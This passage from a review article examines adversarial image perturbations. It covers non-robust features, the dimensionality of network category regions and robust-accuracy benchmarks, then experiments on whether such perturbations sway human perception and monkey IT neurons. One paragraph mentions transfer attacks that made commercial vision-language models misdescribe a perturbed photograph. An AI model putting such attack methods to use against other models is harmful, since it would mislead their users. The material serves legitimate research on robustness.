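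In one version, they chose the target category at random for each image. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a "cat". The fixed rule makes the visible content actively misleading, since a network that learned from it would call every normal dog a cat. The new networks reached these accuracies on normal test images:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (a few broad categories) |
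| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. With the fixed rule, the new network could have learned the right answers only from the perturbations in its training images, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs and predict the category there. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbations work only because of accidents in one network's training.

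A companion experiment kept only the features that a robust network uses. For each training photograph, the researchers took an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity as the photograph in the robust network's second-to-last layer. A new network trained on these images without any attacks was accurate and fairly robust. When the researchers used a standard network to make the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the sensitivity depends on the training images as well as the training method.

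Shared features would also explain transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one network fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images from the fixed-rule version. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by perturbations computed on the original network.

Critics have narrowed the claim. Gabriel Goh found that in the random version, the perturbations make some visible features correlate slightly with the new labels. A network can get a small part of its accuracy from this correlation, but it cannot explain the fixed-rule result, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran raised a bigger problem. He constructed perturbations that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls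 such cases "adversarial bugs" and argues that the theory does not cover them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that perturbations can have other causes. The experiments show that networks learn from useful non-robust features and that attacks exploit them, but not that every successful attack does so.

This result weakens the argument from task optimisation, which assumes that there are few ways to recognise objects well. In these datasets, patterns that people do not notice are enough for fairly good recognition, and ordinary training does not discourage a network from using them. However, the relabelling experiment does not identify the patterns, which might, for example, be textures at high spatial frequencies. It also does not show whether the human visual system fails to register them or registers them but gives them little weight.

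### How much of image space a network assigns to a category

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli looked at the whole space of possible images, most of which look like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a category c as the set of all images to which the network gives that category a probability above 0.9:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

Their program draws samples from this set by starting with an image of random pixel values and following the gradient until the probability passes 0.9.

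They then measure in how many directions the samples spread out, using the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix), then

participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

With variances of 5, 5 and 0, the ratio is 10² / 50 = 2, because the samples spread equally in two directions. With variances of 9, 1 and 0, it is 10² / 82 ≈ 1.2, because nearly all the spread is in one direction.

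A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, or dimensions. The participation ratio estimates how many of these dimensions a set of images spreads over. It was about 3,060 for a standard network's samples of one category and about 10 for real photographs of one category. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's samples spread over more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, and photographs over about 20.

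The same was true of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. Images CLIP matched closely to "a photo of a bedroom" spread over more than 135,000 dimensions, and so did images it matched to a string of random letters. All of these images looked like noise to people.

A thread stretched across a room is far from most points in the room, but a balloon that nearly fills the room is close to all of them. Salvatore and colleagues made this intuition exact for a simple shape. They replaced the perceptual manifold with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that has d dimensions and sits at a random place in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

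(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and in these directions nothing reduces that gap. The second term covers the remaining directions, where there is a gap only if the image lies outside the ellipsoid. As d rises towards D, the first term vanishes. For images of CIFAR-10 size, the squared distance fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

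The ellipsoid shows why adding dimensions should bring every image closer to every category, but it does not match the size of real perturbations. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is about four times the distance of 1.74 produced by changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255.

Salvatore and colleagues tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks that ranged from standard to highly robust. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and their perceptual manifolds lay further from random images. The trend was similar on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, a few categories had ratios of roughly 80 to 300, and some samples from these categories looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. Samples from less robust networks looked like noise.

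These correlations fit the theory, but they cannot show that high dimensionality makes a network fragile. The robust networks became so through adversarial training, which pushes category boundaries away from the training images and may lower the participation ratio as a side effect. The networks also differ in architecture and amount of training data. A causal test would be to lower the ratio by some other means and check whether robust accuracy rises. None of the 18 networks was trained to lower the ratio.

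The sampling method also accounts for part of the result. The program starts from noise and stops as soon as the probability passes 0.9. If a tiny change is enough for a network to reach that point, the sample is still almost pure noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,060. A high ratio therefore partly reflects the sample's short distance from noise.

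The comparison is evidence against an older view that the number of pixel values alone explains this sensitivity. All the CIFAR-10 networks take 3,072 input values, yet some are far more robust than others.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks robust networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its entries with standard networks. These are the figures for the top robust network and the best standard one on each dataset:

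| Dataset and L∞ size | Top robust network, attacked images | Top robust network, normal images | Best standard network, normal images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 reached 46% on CIFAR-10, so progress has been slow. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and better networks may exist elsewhere. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used four high-performing robust ImageNet networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images.

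Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy on normal images. Bunzel found that robust networks scored on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, than standard networks with the same or a similar architecture.

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, are also sensitive to such changes. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns the image into numbers, and concludes that current models are still vulnerable. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports transfer attacks on commercial models. In one example, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described elephants when shown a perturbed photograph of a pizza. Such examples do not establish how often the attacks succeed.

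One possible reason for the low scores is that robust networks are still too small or have seen too few images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined this on CIFAR-10. They put networks with 6 million to 316 million weights through adversarial training on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated images. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With training images of perfect quality, one of these has the form

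loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Mᵝ + E,

where N is the number of weights, M is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the results. E is the loss that would remain however large N and M became.

The formulas helped them choose an efficient combination of network size and training data, and their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71%, a record at the time. But the formulas predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors then available. Relying on scale alone is therefore impractical, though a better training method could change the forecast.

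To find out why the predicted limit was below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team tried to classify these images and were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

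The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had left no recognisable object of the labelled category. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, often because the image now clearly showed something else. Leaving out the invalid images raised the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. So some of the network's errors came from attacks that changed what the picture showed, but most were on images that people could still recognise.

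The human figure is a rough estimate, since it comes from three raters on the research team and assumes perfect performance on 7,371 images they never saw. The attacks also targeted the network. Perturbations designed to mislead human vision might lower human accuracy further, so 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy in the sense used for networks.

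## Do the same small changes affect what people and monkeys see?

The argument that networks process images differently from people relies on the assumption that adversarial perturbations do not affect people, which can mean several things. People may be unable to tell that a photograph of a dog has been perturbed. They may notice faint noise but ignore it and still see a dog. Or they may see a dog every time but still be slightly biased. If asked which of two perturbed photographs of dogs looks more like a cat, they may do slightly better than chance at picking the one that a network classifies as a cat. Each possibility needs its own experiment, because evidence for one does not settle the others.

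### Noticing that an image contains a perturbation

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people to judge whether each of 50 images contained a perturbation. The images were ten photographs of birds, each shown unaltered and with perturbations of L∞ size 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the changes of 1/255. They noticed the changes of 4/255 more often than not, and those of 8/255 more than 80% of the time. They had seen examples and knew what to look for, so people who are not expecting a perturbation would probably miss more.

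Attacks of size 1/255 nevertheless cut the accuracy of two standard networks on the same bird photographs from 74% and 77% to less than 0.2%. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) also reports a pilot test in which people could not detect the small perturbations used in most of its analyses. So some changes that people hardly ever notice make networks fail almost completely. But perturbations of 4/255 and 8/255, the sizes that robustness benchmarks commonly use, are often visible to someone looking for them. At those sizes, the important question is whether the perturbation changes what people think the picture shows.

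### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to mislead people with perturbations computed on networks. To improve their chances, they computed each perturbation against ten networks at once and gave each network a first stage that blurs the outer parts of the image, as the eye does. The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32/255, large enough for people to see.

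Thirty-eight people saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of black-and-white noise patterns. They then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The perturbation added to the photograph pushed the networks towards the wrong label. In the control condition, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size the same but removes nearly all of its effect on networks. On two networks not used to compute the perturbations, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down versions changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

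People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down, as in the control. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later estimated the increase over the control at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

Elsayed and colleagues ran a second test to check whether the perturbation caused more mistakes only by hiding useful parts of the picture. This time both labels were wrong, and the perturbation had size 40/255. For example, people might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and be asked whether it was a cat or a dog. If the perturbation only hid things, people would choose each label half the time, but they chose the targeted label more often for all three groups of objects (pets, dangerous animals and vegetables). The bias was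 statistically reliable when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

Elsayed and colleagues write that the perturbed images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time, and suggest that feedback within the visual cortex may protect people from the perturbations. In a follow-up by Veerabadran and colleagues, however, fifty people classified the cats and dogs with no time limit and still made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed images, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The brief presentation may therefore have magnified a small effect that also exists without it. Some of the difference in errors may come from perturbations that cover the details people use to tell a cat from a dog.

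### Guessing what a machine will say

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can work out what a network will call an adversarial image. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, who answered at their own pace. In most of the experiments, participants had to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label.

Few of the images were photographs with faint changes. Five experiments used "fooling images", patterns that show no real object but that a network confidently classifies as one. For example, AlexNet classified a round golden blob as a bagel. The other experiments used handwritten digits with some pixels altered, photographs with a visible patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a strange surface texture.

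Zhou and Firestone counted how many participants matched the network more often than guessing would predict. The figure was between 81% and 98% in every experiment, and they concluded that human and machine classification are robustly related. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, re-analysed the data and calculated how often the average participant matched the network:

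| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, find the image that fits a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
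| Altered digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with altered texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 labels. A person who guesses at random on 48 images will match the network about once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. By this rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing. None of the 335 real participants matched the network on half or more of the images.

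Dujmović and colleagues then ran five new experiments, each with about 200 people, to find the source of the remaining agreement. They suspected that participants were using simple features such as colour to rule out labels. For example, the network labels a pattern containing a bright orange curve as a volcano. Among random labels, "volcano" may be the only one that fits the curve, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives that fit it too. Over ten such patterns, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with well-matched ones, where guessing would give 25%. The network had chosen its label with over 99% confidence from 1,000 categories, which included all of these alternatives.

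Agreement between people and networks also depended on the choice of image. For the same ten categories, agreement was well above chance on the patterns that other people had rated most like the category, and below chance on those rated least like it. On newly generated static images, agreement was at chance, and no single image did reliably better. Choosing patterns that at least nine of ten networks named the same way did not help either. Two networks then agreed more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were well matched.

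The two groups of researchers reached different conclusions partly because they asked different questions. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people and networks agree at all, and found that they do. Dujmović and colleagues measured how much they agree, and found that most of the agreement disappears with harder alternative labels and other images. Zhou and Firestone had tried to make the choice harder by offering the network's second choice as the alternative. But when a network gives its first choice 99% confidence, its second choice need not be the label that people find most tempting. The later experiments are the better guide to how similarly people and networks classify these patterns.

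Neither paper tests the faint perturbations that made the subject famous. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could guess which label a tiny change spread over a whole photograph was meant to produce. They added that such a failure might reflect the limits of the eye, or even of the computer screen, rather than a difference in how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight cannot be the main explanation, because networks also fail when an object's colour or pose changes in ways that anyone can see. People notice these changes but do not treat them as evidence about what the object is.

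### A small bias without time pressure

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller perturbations, with L∞ sizes from 2/255 to 16/255, and gave people unlimited time. Each of their main experiments had about 390 participants. On every trial, participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Because both copies showed the same object, the object gave no reason to choose one over the other, so the experiments could detect even a weak effect of the perturbations.

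The researchers used three kinds of pair to rule out different explanations:

- In one experiment, both copies showed a cat, one perturbed to look more like a cat to networks and the other less. People might choose between these simply because one looks sharper.
- In another, one copy of, say, an omelette had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. This equalises the amount of noise, though one copy may still look more distorted.
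- In the third, the two copies had perturbations towards different categories, such as "cat" and "truck". Participants judged which was more cat-like in some blocks of trials and which was more truck-like in others. Sharpness or distortion alone cannot explain why the preferred image changes with the question.

In all three experiments, people favoured the same image as the networks. Averaged over perturbation sizes, the bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. Larger perturbations had larger effects, but the bias was reliable even at 2/255. In the experiment with two target categories, people's choices matched the 2/255 perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations.

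A group would score 52% if its members picked up the perturbation on 4% of trials and guessed on the other 96%. They could also score 52% if the perturbation swayed them very slightly on every trial, so the average does not show which happened. The network's score is equivalent to picking up the perturbation on about 71% of trials and guessing on the rest. By this measure, the perturbation has some influence on people, but far less than on the network.

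People can show this bias without seeing a cat. Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be it. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A forced choice between two omelette images measures only which one looks more like a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed images, people made relatively few errors, even at a perturbation size of 16/255. In a network, by contrast, the same faint signal that shifts its preference can also change its classification.

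The bias suggests that people and networks share some sensitivity to fine image structure. This shared sensitivity does not seem to require a cortex-like network, since perturbations computed on transformers also biased people. In a direct comparison at 16/255, participants favoured the images made with transformers over those made with convolutional networks. The transformers' perturbations followed object edges more closely, and people tended to prefer the image whose perturbation had stronger edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16).

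### Changes that switch what people report

The perturbations in these experiments came from standard networks. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to target the brain directly. They fitted an encoding model to 22 face-selective neurons in one monkey's IT, then used a program to alter photographs of human faces until the model predicted the pattern of activity that monkey faces evoke. They also tried simpler methods, such as blending a face with the most similar face from the other category.

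Yuan and colleagues measured the size of a change by its mean squared error, the average of the squared changes in brightness over all pixels. They tested errors from 200 to 800, whose square roots give a typical change of 14 to 28 steps per pixel on a 0-to-255 brightness scale. People saw each image for 1.5 seconds and could take as long as they liked to decide whether it showed a human or a monkey. Four or five people judged each altered image. At the largest size, the best version of the model-based method made people call a human face a monkey 64% of the time.

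The two monkeys looked at each image for 100 milliseconds while electrodes recorded from face-selective parts of IT, but they did not report what they saw. The researchers trained a classifier to tell human from monkey faces using the neurons' responses to ordinary photographs, then applied it to the responses to altered ones. The most successful methods made it classify about a fifth of the altered human faces as monkeys. Patterns of noise were easier to turn into faces. Blending in a face misled people 94% of the time and the classifier about 90% of the time. The results for monkey faces altered to look human are hard to interpret, because merely degrading those images also changed the classifier's output.

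Images that misled people also tended to mislead the monkeys' neurons. The correlation was about as strong as it could be given the differences between individuals, while the correlations with networks were mostly weaker. Perturbations computed on 14 standard networks had almost no effect on either people or neurons, even at the largest size. These participants had over a second to look and saw no noise patterns afterwards, so the result fits the finding that such perturbations affect people mainly when time is short.

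In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) obtained much larger effects without brain recordings. They used robust networks to compute perturbations with an L2 size of up to 30 on colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly, a perturbation of size 30 changes each colour value of each pixel by about 20 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Random noise of this size does not stop people from recognising objects, and the L2 distance between two ordinary ImageNet photographs is typically about 130.

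In the experiment, 119 people saw images for 200 milliseconds, with no noise patterns afterwards, and picked one of nine animal categories. When the perturbation was designed only to disrupt the original category, about 90% of answers at size 30 named a different category. When it was designed to target a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category had no such effect at these sizes, and neither did perturbations from a standard network with the same architecture. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so these effects do not depend on a very brief glimpse.

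This is much closer to a changed percept than a 52% preference between two omelettes, because the participants were naming what they saw and the target was only one of nine options. But it is debatable whether they were mistaken. If a perturbation adds faint feathers and a beak to a photograph of a dog, "bird" may be a fair description of the result. Elsayed and colleagues raised this problem for any attempt to fool people who have plenty of time, because human judgement is also the usual standard for what a picture shows.

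The same problem arises with the attacked CIFAR-10 images that misled both people and the best robust network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The researchers contrast these human errors with the earlier finding that people resist perturbations when they are not rushed, and argue that making networks more human-like will not by itself make them immune to attack. Like Gaziv and colleagues, they attacked robust networks, and the perturbations that fool such networks seem to alter features that people also use.

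### How the sizes compare

The studies measure the size of perturbations in different ways, but all the sizes can be converted to a typical change per pixel value, in brightness steps out of 255. For the L∞ studies, the stated size is an upper limit on this change.

| Who or what saw the images | Typical change | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard networks, birds (Redgrave and Czajka) | up to 1 | accuracy falls from about 75% to below 0.2% |
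| Standard networks, human faces (Yuan and colleagues) | 1.4 | half of the faces classified as monkeys |
| People, no time limit (Veerabadran and colleagues) | up to 2 | 52% of choices follow the perturbation, against 50% by chance |
| People, 200 milliseconds (Gaziv and colleagues) | 20 | about 90% of answers leave the original category |
| People, 1.5 seconds, human faces (Yuan and colleagues) | 27 | half of the faces classified as monkeys |
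| People, 63 or 71 milliseconds (Elsayed and colleagues) | up to 32 | 4 to 9 percentage points more errors |

The two rows on faces allow the most direct comparison because the task was the same. Yuan and colleagues report that the networks' threshold, measured in mean squared error, was more than 100 times lower than that of people and monkeys. Per pixel, people needed a change about 19 times as large as the networks did, and about 11 times as large when monkey faces had to pass for human ones. The change that misled people was nearly as large as the one needed to blend a human face halfway into the most similar of 250 monkey faces.

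These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Nobody can compute the gradients of a brain, so researchers attack a model instead, and any mismatch between the model and the brain makes the perturbation less efficient. People might therefore be misled by smaller changes than the experiments found. Gaziv and colleagues allowed for this by comparing people with a second robust network that had not been used to compute the perturbations. People still needed changes about twice as large as that network did to be disrupted equally often, a far smaller gap than the one between people and standard networks.

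## Are neurons in monkey visual cortex more stable than units in a network?

An image has to change far more before people name a different object than before a standard network does. This could be because neurons in the ventral stream barely respond to small changes, or because single neurons do respond but the brain combines their responses in a way that cancels the effect. Electrode recordings in monkeys can help to decide, because they measure neurons directly. They favour the second explanation, since small perturbations can greatly change the response of a single IT site, though apparently less than they change the response of a unit in a standard network.

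### Why nobody knows the worst perturbation for a neuron

A white-box attack on a unit in a network requires the weight of every connection between the image and the unit, and nobody has these weights for a monkey. Finding an attack by testing image changes on the animal is also impractical, because an image has so many pixel values and each measurement must be repeated many times to average out the neuron's variability.

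Researchers therefore attack a model of the neuron and show the resulting image to the monkey. This gives only a lower bound on how much the neuron's response can change. If its rate changes by 50 spikes per second, the largest possible change is at least 50, and an attack on a better model might have produced a larger one. An attack on a network unit uses the unit's own gradients, so it should come much closer to the maximum.

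The fruit fly is a partial exception, because anatomists have mapped the connections of its visual system. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, attacked a network of 45,669 model neurons wired according to that map. A decoder used the network's activity to predict whether an approaching object would hit the fly. Its accuracy held up under flicker and noise. It collapsed when the researchers gave the object a surface texture computed from the network's gradients, so copying the wiring of a real visual system does not by itself make a network stable.

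A wiring diagram would not be enough to find an animal's worst perturbation either. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) studied many copies of a fly model with the same wiring but different learned connection strengths and time constants. He computed the smallest perturbation he could find that reversed the direction of motion decoded from one copy, then applied it to the others, where it worked only 15% of the time. The fly model needed a perturbation about twice as large as a convolutional network with the same number of parameters did, but larger convolutional networks needed nearly as large a perturbation as the fly model.

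### Attacking IT sites over six days

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tightened the lower bound for monkey IT by correcting their model as they went along. Their procedure was a loop:

1. Record the responses of IT sites to unaltered images and fit an encoding model to them.
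2. Attack the model, looking for the change of at most size ε that most alters a site's predicted response.
3. Show the perturbed images to the monkey and record the real responses.
4. Fit the model again with the new responses included, and compute new perturbations.

They repeated this over six days. The refitting matters because an attack tends to exploit the model's errors. The permitted change with the largest predicted effect is likely to be one whose effect the model overestimates. Refitting to the neuron's recorded response to that image corrects the model where it was most wrong. This procedure resembles adversarial training, except that the correct answers come from the monkey's neurons.

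Spikes per second and the activity of a network unit have no common scale, so Guo and colleagues divided each change by the range over which the site or unit normally varies. For an image x, the normalised sensitivity is

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x + δ) − r(x)| / s,

where r is the response and s is the spread of responses over clean images. Suppose a site's responses to ordinary photographs have a spread of 40 spikes per second, and a perturbation raises its response to one of them from 60 to 120. Its normalised sensitivity is then at least 60/40 = 1.5. In other words, a small change to one photograph has moved the site further than it typically moves between different photographs.

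The 21 IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers. But they were slightly more sensitive than units in robust networks.

The measured sensitivity of the sites is a lower bound. If their true sensitivity is higher, the gap between them and the robust units is even wider, so the finding that the sites are more sensitive than robust units is fairly secure. Their tenfold advantage over standard units is less secure, since better attacks on the neurons could shrink it. The experiment cannot separate how much of that factor of ten comes from the neurons and how much from the attack.

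Guo and colleagues also tested whether a perturbation could override a site's preference for one category of object. They perturbed images from a category to which a site responded weakly, aiming to raise its response. Perturbations with an L2 size of 10 raised the sites' responses to about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered images of the preferred category. If spread evenly across the image, a perturbation of that size would change each pixel value by 6.6 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

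The paper is inconsistent about how large a perturbation must be before a non-preferred image matches a preferred one. The main text gives an average of slightly over 2.5, while a figure caption gives an average of 4.0 ± 1.6 and a value of 2.5 for one example site. Because the caption distinguishes the two numbers, 4.0 is probably the average, and the main text may have used the example site's value by mistake. Either way, the change is small, between 1.6 and 2.6 brightness steps per pixel value. In the experiment described earlier in which people named animals, a perturbation of size 30 moved about 90% of answers out of the original category. IT sites lose their preference at roughly a tenth of that size.

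Some of the perturbations were too faint to notice. When people tried to detect perturbations of size 1, they were right 51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

A comment published in August 2022 called the main experiment illuminating but disputed how the study interpreted and phrased its results. The study's title is open to objection because a "neural representation" in neuroscience usually means the joint activity of many neurons, whereas the experiment measured the sensitivity of one site at a time. A robust network whose units are as stable as IT sites may still be much easier to fool than a monkey.

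### How perception can be stable when single sites are not

Guo and colleagues present their result as a paradox, because primate vision is the standard example of robust perception, yet its neurons are fairly easy to perturb. They suggest that the population of neurons may correct errors in individual neurons.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose n sites each respond more strongly to dogs than to cats, all by the same amount, and the brain decides by taking their average. Write gᵢ for the gradient of site i, and suppose that every gradient has length G. For small changes, a perturbation of L2 size ε can shift one site by at most εG. The most it can shift the average is

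ε · ‖(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n‖.

If all the gradients point the same way, this equals εG and averaging gives no protection. If they are perpendicular, it equals εG/√n. With 100 sites, the attacker can then move the average only a tenth as far as they could move a single site, but the average still differs as much between dogs and cats. A perturbation could therefore reverse the preference of any one site and leave the decision unchanged.

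Reading from many units does not guarantee stability. AlexNet's classifier takes a weighted sum of 4,096 units, and small perturbations still fool it. Stability depends on how much the units' gradients, once weighted by the readout, reinforce or cancel each other, and nobody has measured this for the readout in a monkey's brain.

Units can also stabilise one another through inhibition. In *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) simulated networks whose units suppress their neighbours, as many cortical neurons do. This made the units more selective and protected them against adversarial perturbations better than a design in which each unit computes its response independently. For a plain weighted sum, all the images that produce a given response lie on a flat surface in image space. Inhibition bends this surface, which provides the protection.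 This mechanism may help to explain why IT sites appear more stable than standard units. It does not solve the paradox, because recordings from IT already include the effects of any inhibition there. The difference between sensitive sites and stable perception must arise from how the sites combine, or in later stages of the brain.

### Moving chosen sites and leaving others alone

The averaging argument assumes that different sites respond to different small changes. A later experiment from DiCarlo's laboratory bears on this assumption, although it was designed to raise the activity of chosen IT sites in three macaques without disturbing the other recorded sites (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025, *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*).

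Each experiment took two days. On the first day, the researchers recorded responses to at least 10,000 natural images and fitted a robust ResNet-50 to the recording sites, typically ten. Overnight, a program computed perturbations for new photographs. It rewarded a rise in the target site's predicted response and heavily penalised changes in the other sites' predicted responses beyond a small allowance. On the second day, the monkeys saw the original and perturbed photographs for 100 milliseconds each.

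The researchers measured shifts in units of σ, the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural images. About 4σ covers nearly the whole range from a site's weakest to its strongest normal response. In one experiment they targeted three sites in turn, using 50 photographs:

| Target site | Range over original photographs (spikes per second) | Average over perturbed photographs | Average shift |
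| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 54 to 294 | 514 | 5.4σ |
| 2 | 78 to 223 | 252 | 3.8σ |
| 3 | 27 to 164 | 152 | 3.5σ |

The rates are so high because each electrode picked up several neurons. The first two sites responded more strongly to the average perturbed photograph than to any of the originals. Sites the program had not targeted typically changed little, even if they were among the three it could drive strongly at other times. So at least some IT sites have gradients that point in clearly different directions, as the averaging argument requires.

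The researchers then tried to shift up to five sites together. The typical shift along the intended direction was 2.7σ. If five sites share such a shift equally, each moves by about 1.2σ (2.7/√5), which fits the idea that a group is harder to move than any one member. The shift is still substantial, so small populations can be shifted too. For single images, the ratio of unintended to intended change was 1 to 2.6. The unintended changes varied between photographs and partly cancelled, so averaging over images improved the ratio to 1 to 4.9. A brain area that sums its input from IT over a second or two would benefit from the same cancellation.

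The typical shift of 2.7σ may somewhat overstate how far a typical combination can be shifted. In three of the four experiments on combinations, the researchers chose eight directions that the model ranked as easiest to move and only two that it ranked as hardest. The model's ranking was broadly right, and some directions were much harder to move than others. Ten sites are also a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in macaque IT. Recognition may depend on the hard combinations or on the easy ones.

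Gaziv and colleagues also checked that the method did not depend on showing unrelated images in random order. They photographed twelve scenes with a smartphone and cut each into a sequence of eight views, each shown for about 180 milliseconds, to imitate how the eyes jump around a scene. The shifts were about as large as before (2.9σ, compared with 3.2σ), but each view needed its own perturbation. According to the model, adding the same pattern to every photograph would have no net effect in the intended direction.

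The model consistently predicted larger and more precise shifts than the neurons showed. To see how much of the shortfall came from fitting the model to the sites, the researchers replaced the monkey with a simulated one, made from units of the same network. Even with as many training images as ImageNet contains, the ratio of intended to unintended change was five times lower than predicted. The lower bound in the 2022 study may therefore be far below the sites' true sensitivity, since an attack through a fitted model can fall far short even when the model has exactly the right units to draw on. However, the factor of five describes precision, so it cannot be used to correct the estimate of the sites' sensitivity.

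### Can IT activity change without a change in what the monkey sees?

Gaziv and colleagues judged by eye that their perturbations were nearly imperceptible. They propose that the neural code is degenerate, meaning that many different states of IT correspond to nearly the same percept. On this view, the brain would not need to correct the changes in IT, because they lie in directions that don't affect perception.

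The experiment does not establish this, since the monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot and never reported what they saw. The researchers judged visibility by inspecting the images themselves. They limited the side effects on other sites rather than the size of the image change, so the shifts cannot be placed on the ε scale used in 2022. Other researchers have trained monkeys to report when a pulse of light stimulates a patch of their IT cortex, so some artificial changes there do reach perception. Testing degeneracy would require recording from IT sites while the animal judges the perturbed images.

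The experiment on human and monkey faces described earlier comes closest, since a classifier using many face-selective sites at once tended to make the same mistakes as people. This suggests that the joint activity of IT sites matches perception better than the activity of a single site, though the recordings came from monkeys and the judgments from people.

### Brain scans of people viewing altered images

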